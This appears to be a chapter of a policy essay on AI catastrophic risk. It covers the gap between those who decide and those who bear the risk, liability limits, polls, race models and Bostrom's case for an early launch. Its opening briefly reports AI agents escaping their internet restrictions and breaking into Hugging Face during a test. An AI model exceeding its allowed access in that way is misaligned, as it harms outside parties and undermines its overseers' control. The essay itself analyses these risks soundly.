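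Even reports written within days of the September pause disagree about what prompted it. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's account, pointed to the agent that got past its internet restrictions on September 20. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Some work that looks like a response to recent events began for other reasons. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they had not motivated his study, though he thought they had made the public and policymakers take AI risks more seriously.

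We cannot observe 2026 without the Hugging Face attack, so the sequence of events alone cannot show whether the near misses caused companies to delay releases. A partial test would be whether companies that discovered breaches delayed more releases than similar companies that did not. That comparison would be difficult because every company read about the others' accidents, and those that looked hardest for breaches were probably more cautious to begin with. Company plans from before July would be better evidence. If they already included the delays, the near misses had less effect than the timing suggests.

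## Who decides, who bears the risk, and how do their interests differ?

OpenAI decided how to run the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and later when to pause its work. Hugging Face had no say in either decision. Similarly, a few companies and governments decide how to develop frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, but everyone else would share the harm from a catastrophe.

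A decision-maker can picture a catastrophe clearly and still accept more risk than other people would, because she gets more of the gains and can lose only a small part of what they could lose combined. This explanation works less well for extinction, because it would kill her too.

### What a company can lose

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The law often deals with harmful externalities by making companies pay for the damage they do. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has good reason to buy any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents.

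Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that liability gives firms too little incentive to reduce risks when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. A court can't collect more than the defendant has. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the firm can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safety measure that removed the risk would leave society $8 billion better off but the firm $1.5 billion worse off.

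In general,

firm's expected loss = probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Once the harm exceeds $50 billion, its size no longer affects the firm's calculation, so a disaster that costs $100 trillion counts for no more than one that costs $100 billion. The directors may understand the numbers perfectly, even though this looks like scope insensitivity from outside. Shavell added that such a firm has little reason to insure itself fully, because part of the premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for.

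The problem is milder where courts hold a company liable only for carelessness. Suppose a company's expected loss from liability is $0.5 billion, and a careful firm would take a measure that costs $0.3 billion and halves the risk. If the company had to pay for any harm it caused, it would not take the measure, which would reduce its expected loss by only $0.25 billion. It would take the measure if doing so freed it from liability, because it would then avoid the full $0.5 billion. But courts then have to know what a careful firm would have done, which is difficult when a technology has no track record.

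Some evidence suggests that companies respond to these incentives. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that the subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%. The effect is modest and concerns routine pollution rather than disasters.

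Japanese law made TEPCO liable without limit for nuclear damage from its Fukushima plant, but required it to hold only 120 billion yen of cover. The costs of the disaster passed 20 trillion yen. The government supplied much of the money and took control of the company in 2012, so taxpayers ended up carrying a risk that TEPCO's managers had accepted.

AI companies are worth far more than $50 billion. Before selling shares to the public in 2026, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Even such a company might not be able to pay for $1 trillion of harm, because most of its value is profit that investors expect in future, and a disaster on that scale would probably wipe that out. The victims would be left with whatever cash and equipment remained. Insurance may not cover the rest. CBS News'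 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's admission that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### When nobody is left to punish

Wiener's idea of underdeterrence takes this further by arguing that the threat of punishment is weakest for the worst outcomes. For ordinary accidents, the penalty grows with the harm until the harm reaches the value of the company's assets. A disaster that destroyed governments would also destroy the courts, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or punish anyone.

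Prosecutors also struggle to win convictions when the courts survive a disaster. The Tokyo court acquitted TEPCO's executives partly because it thought the forecast of a giant tsunami was too unreliable to act on. The evidence for an unprecedented danger will usually be forecasts like that one, so executives can often argue that they had no duty to believe it.

Managers have reasons besides the law to be careful, including conscience, reputation and concern for their families. Underdeterrence means only that the law adds little to these motives when the potential harm is greatest.

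### Votes for relief

Governments can regulate a danger that companies have too little reason to prevent, but politicians get little reward for doing so. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

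Voters in other countries also reward relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's aid after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote in the affected areas by about 7 percentage points, and that about a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election.

Voters may sensibly ignore prevention because its results are so hard to see. Suppose a policy cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of a four-year term without the disaster rises from 96% to 98%, so in almost every term, voters would see the same result with or without the policy. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may distrust such spending, because they can't easily tell useful prevention from waste or favours to special interests.

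AI safety has a similar problem. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered American voters for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Half said AI was moving too fast, and voters from both parties wanted the public to decide its future. Yet they ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Bores's group had good reason to want a higher ranking, which makes this result more believable. A politician who ignores AI may therefore lose very few votes, even if most voters are disappointed.

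People who haven't been born can't vote, so an elected government has little reason to weigh their interests against those of people alive today. For example, keeping nuclear weapons might make people safer today by deterring wars, while exposing people who live three centuries from now to a much larger accumulated risk.

### Choosing risks for other people

Decision-makers might also treat a risk differently simply because someone else would suffer the loss. Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu (2020) pooled 128 comparisons between choices people made for themselves and choices they made for others. On average, people took slightly more risk for others, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

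Part of the difference may come from loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In experiments by Ola Andersson and colleagues (2016), people who chose for others were less loss-averse than those who chose for themselves. When no losses were possible, the two groups took about the same amount of risk. The effect is small, and the experiments involved modest amounts of money and usually affected one or a few other people. Money and votes might explain why a company would risk millions of lives, but this effect hardly does.

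Power may make decision-makers more willing to take risks. In *Power, optimism, and risk-taking* (2006), Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported five studies in which people who felt powerful, or were prompted to think about power, were more optimistic about dangers and more willing to take risks. In one study, participants chose between a certain result and a gamble in fighting a deadly disease, and those thinking about power favoured the gamble more than the others did.

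Later research complicates the link between power and risk-taking. Jon Maner and colleagues (2007) found that people who wanted power became more cautious once they had it, especially when they could lose it. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that many experiments compare powerful people with powerless ones and leave out a neutral group, so the difference may arise because powerlessness makes people more careful. Most of these studies also gave people a brief feeling of power in a laboratory, which is very different from running a company for years. Whatever the effect of power, founders are likely to be optimistic because pessimists rarely start companies.

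### Which groups see less danger

Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans about hazards such as nuclear power and handguns. White men consistently rated the risks lower than white women and non-white men and women did. In an earlier study, Slovic and two colleagues had traced most of the gap to about 30% of white men, who saw very little danger in any of the hazards. Those men were richer, better educated and more trusting of experts and authorities than others.

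One explanation is that such men have more control over dangerous technologies and benefit more from them. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2007) surveyed about 1,800 Americans and found that the gap came mainly from men who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. Their explanation was that people play down a danger when admitting it would threaten their standing in their group. On this view, a gun owner resists the claim that guns are dangerous because it sounds like an attack on people like him.

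The pattern does not appear everywhere. Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid (2011) found no significant difference between how men and women in Sweden perceived risk, but Swedes with a foreign background saw more danger than others did. Sweden's greater equality between the sexes might explain why men and women did not differ significantly, which would support the explanation based on control and benefit, but one survey can't establish this.

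None of this shows which group is right about a hazard. But if the people who make decisions about a technology come mainly from groups that see less danger, they may choose a level of risk that most others would reject, even if they are all honest.

### Consent to the first atomic test

On July 16, 1945, Manhattan Project scientists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. They had calculated that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Only a small group knew that anyone had raised the question, so only they could accept or refuse whatever risk remained.

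One of them was the physicist Arthur Compton, who supervised much of the early work. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had done much of the calculation, denied that anyone had worked out such a probability and said the disaster was impossible. Compton's 1956 memoir gives a stricter standard, recalling that he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of ending humanity.

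With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The war was killing more people than that on a typical day, so someone could have defended the risk as a way to end the war sooner. Most Americans might well have agreed. It is less clear that people in neutral countries would have, and secrecy made it impossible to ask any of them.

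The Trinity test harmed people who had no say in it. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning. Congress had a programme to compensate people exposed to nuclear tests, but did not extend it to these New Mexicans until 2025, eighty years after the test.

Companies that develop AI talk openly about the danger, so secrecy doesn't prevent anyone from asking the public about it. Opinion polls give some idea of what the people who bear the risk would choose, but they are crude, since people answer in seconds and nobody has to follow the result.

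### What the polls found

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

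The summer's breaches probably didn't create this view. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% already held it, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. Another 16% were unsure, so the two polls are not exactly comparable.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When they had to choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development over staying ahead of other countries, and 23% chose the reverse.

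Many Americans want both caution and speed in AI development. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults conducted the same week, most preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China. Respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos question had to rank these aims, which probably explains why safety appeared to be the clear priority there. Majority support for a slower pace seems solid, but how much people would give up for it seems uncertain.

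The respondents in all these polls were Americans, who live in the country where most of the leading companies are based and can vote for the government that regulates those companies. People in most other countries would bear the same catastrophic risk with even less influence over it.

### Do experts worry more than the public?

Wiener predicted that experts would worry more than the public about catastrophes without precedent. AI researchers as a whole do not fit that prediction.

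Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts in 2024 and found the experts much more hopeful about AI. According to figures published by AI Directory, 84% of experts but only 44% of the public expected AI to help medical care over the next twenty years, and 73% of experts but only 23% of the public were positive about its effect on how people do their jobs. Even so, both groups wanted more regulation.

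O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and reached a similar result. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a 2023 British government survey. The two groups were much closer on particular harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

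When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. This is limited evidence that researchers are calm about extinction, because someone can think it has a 5% chance and still worry more about losing her job next year. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

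The two groups may also weigh the same facts differently. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments. When experts judged whether a development was good or bad overall, its benefits influenced them about three times as strongly as its risks. Risks influenced the public much more than they influenced the experts. The public was also more concerned about a total loss of human control, which the experts considered very unlikely. The answers were collected in early 2023, so either group may have changed its mind since.

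Financial interest can't fully explain the experts' optimism, because 77% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey worked at universities or research organisations. The experts may know more about the benefits, or people who expect much from AI may be more likely to study it. O'Donovan and colleagues note that sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to doubt it more than those one step away.

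Estimates of AI risk depend partly on who counts as an expert. The AI risk specialists in the 2026 Delphi study gave high probabilities of catastrophe, though they may not represent AI researchers in general. They also disagreed about what to fear. When Saeri and colleagues asked each of them for three main concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, the next most common. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that ends or ruins humanity's future at 99%, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero.

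AI may also be an exception to Wiener's rule because the public can recall examples, though fictional ones. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about its poll brought up the film *Terminator* and said people relate to it. Still, Americans rank extinction below nearer dangers, as Wiener would expect. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 73% for hacking of secure computers and 65% for the loss of many jobs. The poll didn't define "high", so we can't tell whether these people think extinction is more likely than the researchers do.

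### The decision-makers would die too

If an AI system killed everyone, it would also kill the executives who built it and their families. They couldn't shift that loss to anyone else or limit it through bankruptcy. This is a serious objection to explaining extinction risk by a conflict of interest. It suggests that decision-makers who go ahead think the danger is small or that stopping would be worse.

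But people who share a danger equally can still disagree about whether to accept it, because they don't share the gains equally. American government agencies value a small reduction in risk at roughly $13 million for each death it prevents. At that rate, a 1% chance of dying costs a person about $130,000. An executive who expects $100 million from her shares would gain on balance. A nurse who expects $20,000 worth of better medicine and cheaper services would lose. (The true gap is probably smaller, because people demand much more than a proportional payment for large risks to their lives.)

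The objection also leaves out the people who would have lived later, whose loss no executive shares. And it doesn't apply to disasters short of extinction. Someone with money, good doctors and a house far from the city could more easily survive a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid.

Some of the strongest warnings about AI come from people who have worked at the companies building it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems follow human intentions, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than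 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system safe. Both men said current models could not cause extinction.

Hubinger estimated a 10% chance of losing 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and stayed in his job. At least one senior insider, then, can imagine the catastrophe and still continues. He may believe that careful people should do this work. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, but that those at Anthropic had, and continued because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

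According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he could have kept any of his shares in the company. That makes it easier to believe that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, and his complaint was about what competition would push companies to do next. His resignation is therefore better evidence of fear inside the industry than of misconduct.

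Insiders who speak up are also a selected group, because researchers who see little danger have no reason to resign in public and would get no news coverage if they did.

### Warning the shareholders

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells them shares, on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) adds that the company acknowledged that even its own staff have this concern, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

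A prospectus is a poor guide to what a company actually fears, because lawyers tend to include every risk. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue over a risk that was left out. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. But few companies, if any, have told investors that their product might end humanity, and Amodei had given his own estimate though no law required him to.

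A company can exaggerate its warnings more easily than its spending. In a draft that Reuters saw earlier, Anthropic said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, but gave no figure for safety. It has separately said that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. That figure leaves out salaries and other costs, and nobody knows what the right share would be, but later figures can be compared with it.

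Despite the warning, investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The purchases don't show that the buyers thought extinction unlikely, because if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would become worthless along with every other investment. Even an investor who saw a 10% chance of extinction would have no financial reason to buy a rival's shares or government bonds instead.

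People can't learn about the risk of extinction from share prices as they can about a failing product. In lesser catastrophes, limited liability protects shareholders, because someone who paid $83 for a share can lose that money but never has to pay the company's victims. DMNews complains that the law made Anthropic warn these investors, while nobody asked for everyone else's consent. The investors could read the warning and decline to buy, but they would still have faced the risk.

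## How does the gap between deciders and risk-bearers change the speed of development?

The gap usually makes development faster than risk-bearers would choose, and rivalry speeds it up further. But delay also harms people who have no say, mainly those too old or ill to wait for what the technology might offer them.

### The highest risk worth taking

Going faster pays if

gain > added risk × loss

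so the highest added risk worth accepting is the gain divided by the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm gains $50 billion by releasing an AI system a year early and can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. It will accept an added risk of catastrophe of up to 10%. Society gains $1 trillion from the early release and could lose $100 trillion, so it should accept no more than 1%. At an added risk of 5%, the firm expects to come out $25 billion ahead and society $4 trillion behind. The firm's limit is ten times as high as society's because it gets 5% of the gain but bears only 0.5% of the loss.

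Suppose analysts have thought of only some of the ways the system could cause a catastrophe, so they estimate the risk at a fifth of its real level. A firm that stops when the estimate reaches 10% will accept a real risk of 50%, and a regulator that stops at 1% will accept 5%. The difference between the two limits grows from 9 percentage points to 45. If the analysts overestimate the risk fivefold, the firm stops at a real risk of 2% and the regulator at 0.2%, and society loses the benefits of projects that were worth their risk.

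The gap can also make development too slow. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created. If the firm in the example could keep $1 billion of the $1 trillion, it would accept a risk of at most 0.2%, well below society's limit. Development therefore goes too fast only where a firm's share of the gain is larger than its share of the loss.

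Competition raises the firm's limit. If coming second would lose the firm a $200 billion market, speed is worth $200 billion to it, and its limit rises to 40%. Society's limit hardly changes, because people get most of the benefits whichever firm wins.

### Why the leader cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far rivalry could push teams to cut precautions in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

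Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, the best team leads the second by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to it and losing only 0.5, so it would overtake. The leader therefore cuts its safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens when

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

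or 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The second team would now have to go down to 0.2 to win, and losing is worth the same 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5). The chance of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1 it would be 80%, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader could afford every precaution.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they narrow the lead. If skill is spread at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Larger differences in skill reduce the risk because they widen the lead. The risk also rises as teams learn more about one another, since a team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and a leader that knows this has a reason to respond. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real rivals would need such information to check that others were keeping one.

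The percentages mean little because they depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The direction of the effects is more believable. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model applies to any technology in which the first team to succeed gets most of the benefit and teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions.

### A disaster that cancels out

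Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a disaster, however large, may not frighten everyone into slowing down. He models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first state to deploy it pays the cost of deployment and, if the system is safe, wins the whole prize. If the system isn't safe, both states suffer the same harm.

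Take invented figures again. Deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state $10 trillion. With a prize worth V, the two positions are worth

first = 0.9 × V − 0.1 × $10 trillion − $100 billion

second = −0.1 × $10 trillion

The expected harm of $1 trillion appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Being first is better whenever the prize exceeds $111 billion, but the first state gains on balance only if the prize exceeds $1.22 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a state there will deploy even though it expects to lose. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the upper end would rise to $11.2 trillion and the lower end would stay at $111 billion. In the original example, a planner who counted the harm to both states would deploy only if the prize exceeded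 $2.33 trillion.

This result depends heavily on the second line, which assumes that if one state holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than an expected loss. In the suicide region, then, both states would rather stop, but neither trusts the other to. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can last if the harm exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas his assumes that the rival is already accelerating, which the mathematics can't confirm. The cancellation also fails if the rival would deploy later and use the time to make its system safer, because holding back then reduces the danger.

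In the model, a state also has reason to hurry if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks the difference is 5 percentage points, it believes that going first reduces expected harm by 0.05 × $10 trillion, or $500 billion. This exceeds the $100 billion cost of deployment, so the state would go first even if the prize were worthless. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, although at most one of them can be right. Jacob Coxon saw a similar motive at Anthropic.

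Tan considers two main remedies. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would lead to the planner's choice only if it equaled the harm to both states, and nobody could pay that much if the harm were global ruin. The second is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of it would eliminate the suicide region.

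He also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race, because the prize for winning will remain. The training pauses of 2026 seem to be weak evidence against this, since they involved experimental systems, and no company was deciding whether to deploy a system that would win it the race.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the idea that states are trapped in this way. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The third column below shows the paper's illustrative values for that view. The last column represents the added danger by subtracting an invented amount from both states' results, 2 if only one state races and 3 if both do.

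| State's choice | Rival's choice | Value to the state | Value after added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | Race | 0 | −2 |
| Race | Race | 2 | −1 |

In the third column, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the final column, it does better by matching its rival's choice, so mutual restraint can last once both sides expect it.

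A race adds danger by leaving less time to make AI systems follow human intentions. A state might start a war to stop its rival from winning, and the winner might abuse its power. Rapid changes could also overwhelm institutions one after another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others, so they see less to gain from winning. They accept that racing may make sense if a rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does.

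This describes the choice better than a race with only one possible outcome does, but it leaves the hardest part to diplomacy, because a state that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst result in the table. The argument also assumes that each state has a single interest. A leader who expects glory from winning, or a company that expects government contracts, may favour a race that makes most citizens worse off.

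### The case for launching early

The race models include the harm from going too fast but not the harm from waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the fact that everyone alive will die anyway, and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

An average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching now has a chance x of killing everyone, and the alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy when

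(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The threshold rule gives the same answer, since success adds 1,360 years and a failed launch forfeits 1,400. If success led to a life expectancy of only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Choosing between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. People who wait get a safer launch, but some of them die before it happens. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

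(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait about nine years, until it is down to 19%. If it starts below 19%, they should launch at once. They should also launch early if research makes very little progress, because waiting then buys little safety.

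The best launch date changes under other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the nine years become about eleven. If life after the launch is also much better, the best date comes earlier. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for the possibility that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study a finished system. In these models, the best course is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

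### People who cannot wait

Someone with fewer years left to live should accept a higher risk. The table shows the same formula's results for people with different life expectancies, assuming safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year.

| Years left to live | Highest risk at which to launch at once | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | None |
| 20 | 32% | 4 years |
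| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

Illness has the same effect as age, since it shortens the time left. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He concludes that if policy gives priority to the worst off, the launch should come sooner. Risk-bearers therefore have conflicting interests, and a young, healthy and wealthy official who insists on a long delay is also choosing for people who are older, sicker or poorer.

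About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to tens of millions more deaths. The people who died would have had no more say in the delay than others have in a reckless launch.

However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the real rate is about 0.8% (62 million out of 8 billion). With the real rate, the risk at which launching becomes the best choice falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right figure on Bostrom's other assumptions is between about 6% and 19%.

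### Objections to the early launch

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. This is a serious omission for anyone who, like Derek Parfit, cares about future lives. Bostrom states the restriction openly, leaves the wider question for later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also notes that his 2003 paper counted future people and reached a very different conclusion, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Häggström replies that a writer is responsible for which half of an analysis he publishes first, particularly when policymakers might act on it.

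His second objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. For example, they care about what happens after they die. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A survey could test this guess.

Like any calculation of expected loss, the formula also assigns the same loss to a 50% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of half the population. But someone who cares at all about the future of humanity should prefer the certain death of half, because it guarantees survivors.

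Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This would give risk-bearers a real say, but it would not remove the conflict between them, because a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for people who are dying. The main argument for making delay the default is that humanity can end a delay but can't undo its own extinction, though ending the delay later wouldn't help those who had died during it.

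### How much risk a planner would accept

Economists often imagine a planner who weighs everyone's interests equally and has nothing personal to gain. Any disagreement about speed that remains with such a planner in charge must have a cause other than a conflict of interest.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modeled a planner who decides how many years to run an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Jones assumed that people value a year of life at about six times what they spend in a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that well-being can never rise above a certain level, the planner stops after four or five years, with incomes up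 by a little over half and a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that the planner accepts much more risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does, which is also why Bostrom's limits are so high.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare futures in which AI takes over the main decisions in society, ranging from great abundance to extinction. With a realistic aversion to risk, their planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer never to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They find that this preference reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as incomes grow, as Jones assumed in the 33% case. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

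These models differ mainly in how much they assume people gain from becoming very rich or living very long, and better information about AI would not settle which assumption is right. Two well-meaning officials who agreed on every probability could therefore still choose very different speeds of development. A company whose gain is a sum of money has no such doubt about how to value it, so it will find the decision easier.

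### Learning before it is too late

A planner also has to decide when to act, a problem the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is worst for dangers nobody can picture in advance.

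Some dangers appear only when a technology is used, so time alone doesn't resolve the dilemma. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing (expanding a technology and seeing what happens) from learning by waiting (keeping it at the same scale while evidence accumulates). Expansion may be irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits.

One proposal is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets that as the maximum and revises it as evidence comes in. Firms may go more slowly without penalty. For example, the limit might let a company double its users this year, then rise next year if early results are good or stay the same if they are bad.

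Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed outcome than this one when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A firm that bears little of the harm will usually want to go faster than the regulator, so the limit restrains it. If the firm chooses to go more slowly, it has probably seen a warning sign or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from its caution. A tax on expansion below the limit could discourage growth that the regulator considers worthwhile.

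The proof assumes that expansion is irreversible, that the technology is either good or bad, and that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It also assumes that the firm gains when society gains, but bears less of the harm or receives more of the benefit, as with a company protected by bankruptcy. The model has no rival firms or states. Its guarantee concerns the worst case, so the limit may hold back a safe technology when only the firm knows it is safe. The regulator will also set the limit too high if it has not imagined a danger.

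### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has suggested, as one option, capping the risk of existential catastrophe that each leading company may run per month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. The group also estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to delay development by no more than 12 months.

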